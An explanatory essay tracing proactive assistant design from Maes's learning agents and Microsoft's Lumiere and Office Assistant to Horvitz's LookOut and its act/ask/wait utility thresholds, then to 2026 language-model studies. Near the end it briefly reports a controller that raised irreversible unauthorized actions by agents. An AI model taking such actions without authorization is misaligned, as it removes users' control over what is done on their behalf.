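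When the agent made a wrong prediction, it asked the user for the reason. It kept ratings of how important the user considered each person and topic, which helped it interpret new invitations. If the professor accepted an invitation that the agent expected her to decline, and said that the sender was the reason, the agent raised the sender's rating. The size of the change depended on how far her response was from the predicted one, on a scale that ran from declining outright to canceling another meeting to attend. The mail clerk also let her teach it with invented examples. She could make up a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder, and the clerk would store this as a case in which only the sender mattered.

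### How well did the learning agents predict?

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on simulated users to get through several months of meetings quickly. They made up a research group with a professor, her director and some students, mostly modeled on real people, and gave each person a timetable and some preferences. They then wrote a series of meeting requests and decided how each person would respond.

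The first five predictions for each person were essentially random, and the researchers left them off their graphs. After that, mistakes became much rarer. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise while confidence in wrong ones stayed low. The thresholds are useful only if this happens. One agent did well even though its user had unusual preferences. He disliked weekly meetings, so he got many similar one-off requests, which gave the agent more cases to compare.

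The agents also arranged two meetings for the whole group. Each agent rated the possible times by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation, and the program weighted each person's ratings by how important the others considered that person. Importance could be negative, so in principle a person's preference for a time could make it less likely to be chosen. For both meetings, the agents found a slot that everyone could accept.

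These results are encouraging but limited. Maes and Kozierok derived every response from a fixed description of the person, so there was always a pattern to find. They expected real users to be less consistent and the agents to take longer, and they were only beginning tests with real people.

Lashkari, Metral and Maes, in *Collaborative Interface Agents* (1994), tried the method on real mail from two graduate students, whom they called Calvin and Hobbes, using about 100 messages from each over three days. Calvin's agent needed about 40 examples before it could consistently make suggestions, even with "tell-me" set as low as 0.1. He received that much mail in a little over a day. The agent made several mistakes early on, and several more near the end when a new pattern appeared in his behavior. When it could also consult the agent of Hobbes, who had been in the group longer, it made confident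 and accurate suggestions from the start. This probably worked so well because the two had similar habits. Both, for instance, moved messages from the same music mailing list to a folder for later.

The Aberdeen test was larger and came from outside the Media Lab. Payne and colleagues used 408 messages that belonged in 12 mailboxes to compare a nearest-neighbor method, similar to Maes and Kozierok's, with one that derived if-then rules from the same messages. The nearest-neighbor method chose the right mailbox 57 percent of the time, and the rules 65 percent. Both were almost perfect on the larger mailing lists that arrived as digests. But the nearest-neighbor method did badly on a small one, because it chose a mailbox by a vote among the ten closest messages, and a mailbox with few messages can't supply many of the ten.

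Accuracy of 57 percent is only slightly below the range Middleton gives for MailCat's first guesses, and is adequate for a list of suggestions. An agent that filed every message on its first guess would misfile more than four in ten, so it matters a great deal whether the agent's confidence separates good guesses from bad ones. It did in the simulations, but Maes and her colleagues had much less evidence about real users.

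By 1995, the mail agent showed its recommendations in an added column, according to MIT News. That year, Maes told *Wired* in an interview quoted by Elon University that she expected it to become a product within about two years. But the assistant most people met in 1997 came from Microsoft and worked on a different principle.

### Microsoft's hidden experts

An agent that copies what its user has done can't help her with a task she has never managed to do, such as making a chart in Excel. While she is trying, she may open one menu after another, stop, and undo what she has just done. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an attempt to use signs like these to guess what users wanted.

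The project began in 1993, and the researchers first wanted to know whether a person could guess what users wanted. Working with psychologists at Microsoft's usability laboratory, they gave people of varying skill some tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would track what they did and occasionally offer advice. The advice appeared on a second monitor next to the user, but it actually came from an expert in a soundproofed room, who could see the user's screen, mouse movements and typing but didn't know the tasks. Researchers call this design a Wizard of Oz study, after the man behind the curtain.

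The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure what the goal was and whether help would be worth offering, and sometimes recognized the goal only after a period of confusion.

Users knew the system was experimental, yet they read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. Even when the advice was wrong, they would start trying the features it mentioned. The expert saw this, mistakenly concluded that the guess had been right, and gave them more advice in the same direction.

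A program that learns by observing its users could have the same problem, because its suggestions change what it observes. This feedback loop resembles the one Lanier had described, but it happened within a single session and did not require users to start thinking of themselves as machines.

With practice, the experts became more cautious. They offered advice less readily, put it in conditional form ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and broke it into small steps. Horvitz and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how often an expert's first guess was right, so the study shows that bad advice can mislead people in this way, but not how often.

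### One inference in Lumiere

The studies also gave the researchers a list of clues that a person might need help, including searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, and closing a dialog box without using it. Each clue is weak evidence on its own, since someone who pauses may be stuck or may be answering the phone.

Lumiere combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those that point to it. Horvitz and colleagues give a small example that models whether a user would welcome assistance. Her expertise and the difficulty of the task affect how likely she is to need help. Needing help makes a pause and a search through the menus more likely, but distraction also makes a pause more likely.

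The paper shows the arrows without the numbers, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a moderately experienced user would welcome help 10 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. She pauses in 60 percent of the moments when she wants help and in 20 percent of the others, so a pause triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. She searches through several menus in 50 percent of the moments when she wants help and in 5 percent of the others, so a search multiplies the odds by another ten, making them 30 to 9, a probability of about 77 percent.

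If the program also had evidence that her phone had just rung, and she would then have paused whether or not she wanted help, the menu search would be the only useful evidence left. The probability would fall to about 53 percent. In this example, expertise matters even more than the phone call. If an expert who welcomes help only 2 percent of the time paused and searched the menus in the same way, the probability would be about 38 percent.

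The Excel prototype also estimated what the user needed help with. It assigned probabilities to about 40 problems, based on her actions, the state of the spreadsheet and, if she had typed a question, any of the roughly 600 terms it could recognize in it. Each of these probabilities is a goal probability, p(G|E), the probability that the user has goal G given the evidence E. A typed question could change the ranking considerably, but recent actions still counted, so the same words could lead to different suggestions for different users.

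Much of the work went into gathering evidence, because Excel didn't supply a record of what users did. The researchers needed a special version of the program that reported individual mouse and keyboard events. They wrote a small language for grouping these events into patterns such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering", and adjusted the timing for people who worked quickly or slowly. Older events counted for less, since a menu search twenty commands ago has little bearing on what someone wants now. The prototype also kept a profile of the tasks each user had completed and the help topics they had read, and used it to update its estimates of what they needed.

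If the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the suggestion. In one example, it appeared after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The window contained what the researchers called a "volume control", which *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work, describes as a slider between "bother me less" and "bother me more" that moved the threshold. The user could keep typing in her work while the window was open, and if she ignored it, it displayed an apology for the bother and closed.

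The Media Lab agents and Lumiere both let the user decide how sure the program had to be before it acted, but they got their knowledge from different places. A Media Lab agent relied mostly on one person's history, so it was nearly useless on its first day. Lumiere started with probabilities that experts had estimated, so it could help a new user at once, but only if the experts had judged people like her correctly. The Lumiere paper doesn't report how often the prototype guessed right, so it is hard to say how good those judgments were.

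### What Microsoft shipped

Microsoft first used part of Lumiere in the Office 95 Answer Wizard, which interpreted questions that users typed. The Office Assistant followed in January 1997 as an animated character in its own small window. The default character was a paperclip, but users could choose others. One of these, the Genius, was a caricature of Albert Einstein, whom Negroponte used as his example of an unhelpful stand-in.

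Horvitz and colleagues list what the product left out, and Horvitz's own account adds how the tips worked:

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the model | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each application, in less depth |
| The user's skill | A stored profile, updated as she works | Not considered |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
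| A typed question | Combined with recent actions | Analyzed separately |
| Unrequested help | When the probability that she wants help passes a threshold she can change | Tips from a fairly simple set of rules |

The last row is the most surprising given the Assistant's reputation, because the Bayesian part of the product gave its results only when the user asked for them. The unsolicited tips came from a separate rule-based system that the Office team had added on top. The most notorious tip appeared when people began a letter, telling them that they seemed to be writing one and asking whether they would like help.

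### Why did people dislike the Office Assistant?

The Assistant was unpopular enough that Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001, made fun of it in the advertising, and removed it from Office 2007. People have blamed its unpopularity on Microsoft's decision to leave out parts of Lumiere, the timing of the tips, the Assistant's failure to learn, and the character itself.

The researchers favored the first explanation. Horvitz recalls that when they heard about the plan for rule-based tips, they worried the tips would distract people. He hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian approach to decide when to appear, with windows that users could ignore. *Making Agents Less Annoying* calls it ironic that the Assistant came from a project that had a volume control.

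There is good evidence that Microsoft left these things out, because Horvitz and colleagues published the list in 1998, while the Assistant was still a current product. There is much less evidence that people would have liked the Assistant if it had included them. Horvitz says the designs for minimizing disruption "showed promise", but neither he nor the paper reports a user test of Office with the missing parts. The researchers also had an interest in this explanation, since it blames another team's decisions. And the prototype covered only 40 problems in one program, while users could have thousands of goals in each application, so even the full method might have produced a lot of bad guesses.

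The case against the timing of the tips is stronger, because the hidden-expert studies showed that unrequested advice could distract people and send them in the wrong direction, even when it came from a human expert watching the screen. A simple rule had far less information to work with. Someone who types "Dear" at the top of a page has probably begun a letter, so the rule behind the letter tip was often right about the goal. But most people who begin a letter know how to write one, and the rule did not assess whether they wanted help, which Lumiere had treated as a separate question. Still, the studies reported no numbers, and the advice in them came from people. A 2003 experiment on proactive interface assistants tested unrequested help more directly.

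The Assistant's failure to learn would have made the timing worse. It kept no lasting profile and didn't estimate anyone's skill, so it treated someone who had used Word for years like someone who had just installed it. In the invented example above, the same pause and menu search gave 77 percent for a moderately experienced user and 38 percent for an expert, a difference the Assistant could not take into account. Users could tick a box to stop a tip from appearing again, but only one tip at a time. This may well have annoyed experienced users more than beginners. The accounts by Horvitz and his colleagues don't compare the two groups, however, so this explanation rests mostly on how the program worked. Learning would also have taken time, since Calvin's agent needed about 40 examples for a much narrower job.

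The character is the most popular explanation and probably the hardest to assess. Microsoft had already tried cartoon guides in Bob, a 1995 program for beginners that replaced the usual desktop with drawings of rooms. Bob sold badly and Microsoft soon dropped it. But Bob changed almost everything about how people used the computer, so its failure is weak evidence about the guides alone. *Making Agents Less Annoying* makes a more specific complaint about the Assistant's exits, pointing out that a person who is told we don't need their help doesn't turn a somersault for half a minute before leaving. This is a fair criticism of the Assistant's behavior, but it's an observation, not an experiment.

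A face on the screen doesn't have to be a nuisance. The Media Lab agents had one, a small caricature in the corner that showed what the agent was doing. It looked unsure when the agent's confidence was below the "tell-me" threshold, and the user then saw a suggestion only if she asked for it. Horvitz and colleagues had also considered characters, and in a 1995 demonstration video Horvitz discussed using Lumiere's inferences to drive "social user interfaces". Their objection to Office was to how it decided to interrupt. But the Media Lab's face never had to be acceptable to an office full of people who hadn't chosen it, so it is only weak evidence in the character's favor.

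Separating these explanations would have required giving similar groups of users the same tips with and without the character, and the same character with better and worse tips. Microsoft may have come close to doing this. Horvitz reports that the company spent more than 25,000 hours on usability studies for Office 97 and that some of them tested people's reactions to different versions of the Assistant, but he gives no results. The Assistant's removal doesn't separate the explanations either, because the character and its tips disappeared together.

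On this evidence, the timing of the tips was probably the largest single cause. People tolerate silly decoration in software if it stays out of their way, and the character would have irritated people far less often if it had appeared only on request. Lumiere's threshold might have reduced the interruptions, but users would have had to find the right slider setting by trial and error, as Maes's users did with "tell-me" and "do-it". Horvitz and colleagues had experimented with calculating the threshold from the benefits and drawbacks of alerting the user, and Horvitz developed this approach further in LookOut, his scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook.

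## How should an assistant choose between acting, asking and waiting?

An assistant should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz gave this answer in 1999 and built it into LookOut. The assistant needs to estimate how likely the user is to want its help and how good or bad each outcome would be for her.

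### What LookOut did

LookOut added scheduling help to Microsoft Outlook, a mail and calendar program that people operated mostly by direct manipulation. Someone who received an email proposing lunch on Thursday normally had to open her calendar, find the day, and enter the times and a subject. LookOut could do this after one click or none. It debuted in a Microsoft television commercial in the summer of 1998, according to the web page for Horvitz's *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (1999).

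When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples which words go with which category. Horvitz's team first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then kept learning from the user's own mail. If she opened her calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

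LookOut's next step depended on the probability. If it was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still click its icon. If it was higher, LookOut asked whether she wanted to schedule something. If it was higher still, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. It counted from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. It could also interpret phrases like "later in the week" and "grab lunch". When it couldn't find a specific time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left her to finish the scheduling.

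Users could also choose how LookOut behaved. In manual mode it acted only when they clicked the icon, but it could put a red check mark there whenever it would otherwise have acted. Hovering over the icon showed what it would have done, so a cautious user could see how good its guesses were before letting it act on them. In a second mode it opened windows by itself and asked questions in ordinary dialog boxes. In a third, an animated character spoke to the user and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away".

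### Acting or waiting

Suppose first that the assistant can only act or wait. Write p for the goal probability p(G|E), which here is the probability that the user wants to schedule something, given the text of the message. She either has this goal (G) or doesn't (¬G), and the assistant either acts (A) or waits (W), so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each of them a utility between 0 and 1. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the user doesn't want it. The expected utilities are:

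EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(wait) = p × u(W,G) + (1 − p) × u(W,¬G)

The threshold probability, p\*, is the value of p at which these are equal. It is easier to understand in terms of two differences. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(A,G) − u(W,G), and let C be the harm of acting when she doesn't, u(W,¬G) − u(A,¬G). The two options are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × C, which gives:

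p\* = C ÷ (B + C)

If B and C are both positive, the assistant should act when p is above p\* and wait when it is below.

In an example with invented utilities, if the assistant makes an appointment, the outcome is worth 1.0 when the user wants it and 0.2 when she doesn't, because she has to stop and close the window. If the assistant waits, the outcome is worth 0.4 when she wants an appointment, because she has to make it herself, and 1.0 when she doesn't. Then B is 0.6 and C is 0.8, so p\* is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57. If the probability that she wants an appointment is 0.7, acting is worth 0.76 and waiting 0.58. At 0.4, acting is worth 0.52 and waiting 0.76.

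The threshold is above 0.5 because an unwanted appointment does more harm than a wanted one does good. An assistant that acted whenever the user was more likely than not to want the appointment would act a little too often. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so it would be the same for someone for whom both were twice as large.

Horvitz also shows that the threshold should depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window does more harm, and lowering its utility from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold to about 0.63. On a large screen, the same window covers less of her work, and raising its utility to 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.45. If she is in a hurry, making the appointment herself is more of a burden, and lowering the utility of waiting from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the threshold to 0.5. The best choice might therefore differ between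 these cases even if the classifier's estimate is the same.

### Adding the option of asking

Asking (Q) also has two utilities. If the user wants an appointment, a question is usually worse than simply making it, because she has to answer first. If she doesn't, a question is usually better than an unwanted appointment but worse than silence. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 when she wants the appointment and 0.8 when she doesn't. The three expected utilities are then:

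EU(act) = 0.2 + 0.8p

EU(ask) = 0.8 + 0.05p

EU(wait) = 1 − 0.6p

Asking and waiting are equally good when 0.65p = 0.2, at a probability of about 0.31. Acting and asking are equally good when 0.75p = 0.6, at a probability of 0.80. So the assistant should wait below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.80, and act above 0.80.

| Goal probability | Wait | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.36 | Wait |
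| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.845 | 0.92 | Act |

Without the option of asking, the assistant would have acted at 0.7 and waited at 0.4. With that option, it should ask at both. It then acts by itself less often but disturbs the user more often, which she may not expect from a more cautious assistant.

Suppose now that questions are more of a nuisance, perhaps because the assistant speaks them aloud while she is in a meeting. Asking is now worth 0.6 if she wants the appointment and 0.5 if she doesn't. It is better than waiting only when the probability that she wants the appointment is above 0.71, but acting is better still in that range. It is better than acting only when the probability is below 0.43, and there waiting is best. The assistant should therefore never ask, and the single threshold of 0.57 between waiting and acting applies again.

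The same method works with more than three options. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers any number of options whose expected utility changes linearly with the probability. The best choice can change only where two of the lines cross. An option whose line is below some other line at every probability is never the best choice, as with the burdensome question here.

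### What is an answer worth?

An assistant can also decide whether to ask by calculating the value of information, which is how much it can expect an answer to improve its choice, leaving aside the drawbacks of asking.

At a probability of 0.5, the assistant's best choice without an answer is to wait, which is worth 0.7. If it knew what the user wanted, it would act when she wanted the appointment and wait when she didn't, and either outcome would be worth 1.0. The value of information is therefore 0.3. In the first version of the example, asking loses 0.15 if she wants the appointment and 0.2 if she doesn't, or 0.175 on average. That is less than 0.3, so the assistant should ask. In the version where asking loses more, the average loss is 0.45, so it shouldn't ask.

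The value of information is highest, at about 0.34, when the probability is 0.57, the threshold between acting and waiting. At 0.5 the assistant is less certain what the user wants, but waiting is the better choice by a clear margin, so an answer is a little less useful. At 0.1 or 0.95, an answer is worth only about 0.05 because it would rarely change what the assistant did.

This calculation assumes that the assistant receives the correct answer. LookOut's speaking character relied on speech recognition, which can make errors. Suppose it mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, one time in ten. After an apparent yes, the probability is 0.9 and acting is worth 0.92. After an apparent no, the probability is 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.94. The average is 0.93, so the value of information falls from 0.3 to 0.23. With one error in five, it falls to 0.16, slightly less than the utility lost by asking,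 so the assistant should wait instead of asking.

An assistant gains nothing by asking a question whose answer wouldn't change its choice, even if it is unsure what the user wants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how language models handle unclear preferences, gives the example of an apartment search in which the user hasn't ranked her priorities. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the assistant can go ahead without asking.

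### The twelve principles

Horvitz proposed twelve principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation. He listed them without grouping them, but they fall fairly naturally into four groups:

| Purpose | Principles |
|---|---|
| Make the automation worth having | 1. Offer real value over direct manipulation |
| Choose well under uncertainty | 2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals<br>3. Consider her attention when timing a service<br>4. Weigh costs, benefits and probabilities<br>5. Ask questions to resolve key uncertainties |
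| Make poor choices less costly | 6. Let her start or stop the service directly<br>7. Minimize the cost of poor guesses<br>8. Match the precision of the service to the uncertainty<br>9. Let her complete or correct the result |
| Behave well over time | 10. Follow social expectations<br>11. Remember recent interactions<br>12. Keep learning |

The design principles in the third group also affect whether the assistant should act at all, because each one changes a utility or adds an option.

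The simplest case is an assistant that is easy to dismiss. When the user said "go away", LookOut's character nodded and disappeared at once. If closing an unwanted window takes so little effort that the outcome is worth 0.6 instead of 0.2, then C falls to 0.4 and the threshold between acting and waiting falls from 0.57 to 0.40, so the assistant can be wrong more often and still be useful.

Easy correction matters because an assistant can be right about the goal and wrong about the details. The example so far has valued every wanted appointment at 1.0. Suppose LookOut gets the time right in 70 percent of cases, and an appointment at the wrong time is worth only 0.3. Acting when the user wants an appointment is then worth 0.79 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.67. If she can fix the time with a quick edit, so that an appointment at the wrong time is worth 0.6, the average is 0.88 and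 the threshold falls to about 0.63. Horvitz similarly noted that LookOut's mistakes still left the user at roughly the right place in her calendar.

Instead of attempting a whole task or doing nothing, an assistant can do a smaller part of it correctly. If a message says "sometime next week", LookOut can guess a day or just open the calendar at that week. Suppose that, for someone who wants to schedule, the week view is worth 0.8, a correct guess 1.0 and a wrong guess 0.3. Guessing is then better only if the guess has more than about a 71 percent chance of being right. With five working days and no other clue, the chance is 20 percent, so LookOut should open the week.

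Direct invocation has the opposite effect. LookOut's icon was always there, so the user could click it if the assistant failed to offer help. Waiting does less harm when she can easily start the service herself. If waiting is worth 0.7 instead of 0.4 when she wants an appointment, B falls to 0.3 and the threshold for acting without asking first rises from 0.57 to 0.73. If the assistant can also ask, the probability at which it should stop waiting and ask rises from 0.31 to 0.57.

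### How this joins the two camps

Direct invocation shows how Horvitz's analysis connects the two sides of the 1997 debates. The better interfaces Shneiderman worked on raise the utility of waiting, because they let users do more for themselves with less effort. The surprises he objected to lower the utility of unwanted action, and the interruptions he objected to lower the utility of asking. If people have too much to do, as Maes argued, the utility of waiting is lower because the work an assistant leaves undone falls to the user.

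Two people could therefore accept the same formula and probability and still want different things from an assistant. Suppose the first has an excellent calendar and hates surprises, so waiting is worth 0.8 when she wants an appointment and an unwanted action is worth 0. The assistant should then act only if the probability that she wants an appointment is above 0.83. The second is overwhelmed and doesn't mind closing an unwanted window, so the same two outcomes are worth 0.1 and 0.6, and the threshold falls to 0.31. If the probability is 0.5 for both, the assistant should act only for the second person.

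This improves on arguing about whether agents are good in general. It also gives designers a reason to work on both direct manipulation and automation. Horvitz warned against building complicated reasoning to make up for a poor interface, and equally against limiting people to direct manipulation when automation could save them a lot of work.

However, the formula leaves out some of what Shneiderman cared about. It scores one decision at a time, so it has no obvious place for whether the user still understands her software after a month, or feels responsible for what it does. The assistant is also harder to predict when the threshold changes with her attention and screen size. It might respond to the same kind of email by asking a question in the morning and opening the calendar in the afternoon. LookOut's icon helped by showing what the program intended to do, but only for users who looked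 at it. A designer could add a penalty for unpredictability to the formula, but would have to decide how large to make it.

Apart from some data on timing, Horvitz's paper reports no measurements of how often LookOut chose correctly or how much effort it saved. The case for the method in 1999 therefore rested on the reasoning and a working program.

### What do utilities add to a confidence threshold?

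LookOut let users set two thresholds directly, as Maes's agents did with their "tell-me" and "do-it" settings. Users could also enter utilities and have LookOut calculate the thresholds. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who picks a threshold is implicitly making assumptions about utilities. For example, someone who has an assistant act when the probability that the action is wanted is above 0.8, and wait otherwise, is treating an unwanted action as four times as harmful as a wanted one is helpful.

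Explicit utilities help most when the assistant can take several kinds of action. Maes and Kozierok had suggested a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse, but their method gave no way to work out how much higher. If filing a message correctly gains 0.2 and filing it wrongly loses 0.2, the threshold should be 0.5. If deleting a message correctly gains 0.1 and deleting one that the user needed loses 0.9, it should be 0.9. Utilities also let the thresholds change with the circumstances without the user resetting them, and they can show that a question isn't worth asking.

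Tang and colleagues argue that knowing how likely someone is to need help isn't generally enough to decide whether to offer it. Two users may be equally likely to need help, but the assistant may have a good suggestion for one of them and a poor or risky one for the other.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the numbers. A user may not be able to say whether an unwanted window is worth 0.2 or 0.4, and people disagree about who should set these values. Setting a threshold by trial and error may be easier for a single, familiar task.

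Both methods also depend on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. LookOut's first training set shows how calibration can fail. Half of its messages were relevant to scheduling, but suppose only one in ten of a user's real messages is. If the classifier still assumes that half are, a message it scores at 0.80 has a true probability of only about 0.31. In the example, 0.31 is on the border between waiting and asking, but the assistant would be about to act. Learning from the user's own mail, the only correction Horvitz mentions, would reduce this error over time.

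### Does the rule work with language models?

Several recent systems apply cost-sensitive rules of this kind to language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for deciding when to ask. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and estimates how each would change those probabilities. It then asks the question with the highest value of information minus cost, and stops when no question is worth its cost.

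The tests included choosing flights, shopping from vague requests, and a guessing game with two levels of stakes. In the game, the model had to identify an animal from 100 possibilities, for a reward of 1, or a medical condition from 15, for a reward of 10. The researchers compared the method with several alternatives, including never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the scores on the guessing game for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model:

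| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | No questions |

The last column supports Horvitz's argument fairly directly. No single confidence threshold was always best, and the best one fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the penalty for asking a question became high. An assistant tuned for a low penalty would have asked far too many questions when the penalty was high. The comparison also put the new method at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested it against the best of nine alternative settings at each penalty level.

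But the method lost at the two highest costs, where restraint matters most. At a cost of 0.20, it would have done better by never asking. It asks only when it expects to gain, so it was probably overestimating what the answers would be worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for medical conditions, where the reward was ten times as large. The researchers also chose the cost of a question themselves, so the results don't show how much real users would mind being asked.

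Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied a similar rule to unrequested help. Their assistant estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that she would accept it. A rejected offer is a false alarm and has one cost. Silence has another cost, but only if she needed help and would have accepted it. The assistant should make an offer when:

p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help))

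If the user certainly needs help, this threshold is the same as the one for acting or waiting, with the cost of missed help in place of B. If missed help costs twice as much as a false alarm and the probability of need is 0.9, the assistant should offer help when the user has at least a 36 percent chance of accepting it. If the probability of need is only 0.2, that chance must be at least 71 percent. When the estimated chance of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, the model does a second, slower round of reasoning before it decides. This happened in about 11 percent of cases.

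The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to use this method and tested it on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. It offered help in 98.9 percent of the cases that called for it, and 22.9 percent of its offers were false alarms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that they prompted without the method, offered help in nearly as many of those cases, but 51.9 percent of its offers were false alarms. Without the training, Qwen3-8B offered help in only 73.8 percent of the cases that called for it, and 26.7 percent of its offers were false alarms. So the training and the rule together made the model much better at offering help when it was needed, but only slightly better at avoiding false alarms.

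A panel of three language models judged most of these results, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also been the trained model's teacher. That could have biased the scores, but the panel agreed with seven human volunteers on 89 percent of a sample of events, and PRISM still outscored DeepSeek-R1 when people judged.

A separate test by Fu and colleagues shows how much the rule depends on calibration. They gave the untrained model three kinds of threshold:

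| Threshold | Share of needed help offered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4% | 28.2% |
| Based on the two costs | 38.5% | 40.3% |
| Based on the costs and the probability of need | 72.4% | 31.7% |

The fixed threshold was best on both measures. The researchers blame poor calibration, which is plausible, because a formula with two unreliable probabilities can easily do worse than a formula with one. They say the cost-based threshold does better once the probabilities are calibrated. In the trained model, rescaling the probabilities did cut false alarms from 25.2 to 22.9 percent. But their comparison of the three thresholds used only the untrained model, so it is hard to tell how much of PRISM's success came from the cost-based rule and how much from the training.

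The formula is also stated inconsistently. An appendix to *PRISM* gives a threshold equal to one minus the one the researchers derive, and describes it as the default in their code. With the same costs as before, this threshold would require a 64 percent chance of acceptance when the probability of need is 0.9, but only a 29 percent chance when it is 0.2, so the assistant would be most reluctant to help the people who most clearly needed help. It isn't clear whether this affects the main results or only the summary measure that the appendix explains. Until someone settles this, *PRISM* is better evidence for training a model to judge need and acceptance separately than for the cost formula.

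*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) also separates estimating uncertainty from choosing an action. It gives a language model an estimate of how uncertain the situation is, and the model then reasons about which action's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Without this estimate, even models trained by trial and error failed to choose optimally in simple settings.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between relying on confidence alone and also weighing the drawbacks of each action. They used a simulated environment in which language models carry out tasks with software tools. At 1,036 points in these tasks, they copied the state of the environment and tried each kind of action available: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. This let them compare the outcomes of each choice, which a record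 of real use doesn't allow. They scored each outcome by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for interaction and for critical errors, which are irreversible actions taken without the required authorization.

They then tested 18 ways of choosing an action against a baseline that always took the same kind of action. A rule that used only the model's stated confidence scored 0.011 below the baseline, while one that also considered costs scored 0.002 above it. Adding costs also slightly helped a rule based on the model's uncertainty about its next words, but made no difference to one based on how often repeated attempts agreed. The labels were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the labeling three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points they could compare.

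A rule of this kind also needs a realistic estimate of what will happen if the assistant waits. *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail assistant that predicts the outcome of each way of approaching a customer and of leaving the customer alone. It chose the preferred action in 63.7 percent of 509 test cases. When the researchers withheld only the forecast for leaving the customer alone, accuracy fell to 47.9 percent, even though the assistant could still choose that option. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did better than the full system, at about 69 percent, so the result is mainly evidence about what helped this smaller model.

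Liu and colleagues also trained a controller to predict the utility of each action and used its predictions to direct a language model. The controller raised the average score on complete tasks by 0.02 to 0.06 on kinds of task that were new to it, though for two of the three models the gain might have been due to chance. Critical errors increased in every test whose results the researchers broke down, despite the explicit penalty for them, and the researchers describe the improvement as a gain in competence, not safety.

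A large enough expected benefit will outweigh a penalty for unauthorized action, so Tang and colleagues keep permission out of the calculation. Their assistant first rules out every action outside its authorized scope, meaning the actions the user has permitted for the task, and then compares the expected utilities of the remaining actions, which can include asking for permission. If a user has let her assistant fill in appointments but not send invitations, it would have to ask before sending one, even if it were 99 percent sure she wanted it sent.

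## When should an assistant interrupt, and what if nobody answers?

The best moment for an assistant to interrupt is usually a break in the user's work. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant should keep waiting only while a reply is likely enough to justify the delay. Horvitz's formula for choosing whether to act, ask or wait covers neither point unless a designer makes the utilities depend on time.

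A correct and relevant message can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment, such as during a more important task. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were working through their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible wind shear. After the call, they didn't go back to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the resulting problem for wind shear, and crashed.

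### How long do people read before they want help?

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, could do milder harm by opening a calendar over an email that the user was still reading. Horvitz and his team therefore recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. The time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, which is fairly flat for short messages, rises steeply for medium ones and levels off for long ones. Horvitz's plot of one user's data extends to 2,500 bytes (roughly 400 words) and ten seconds. The curve may level off because people stop reading closely once they have found the proposed time.

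LookOut came with a default delay based on these studies, but it could also learn a delay for each user. While the user operated it by hand, it stored the length of each message and the time before the user asked for help, then fitted a series of straight lines to the data. Users who wanted something simpler could set a fixed delay.

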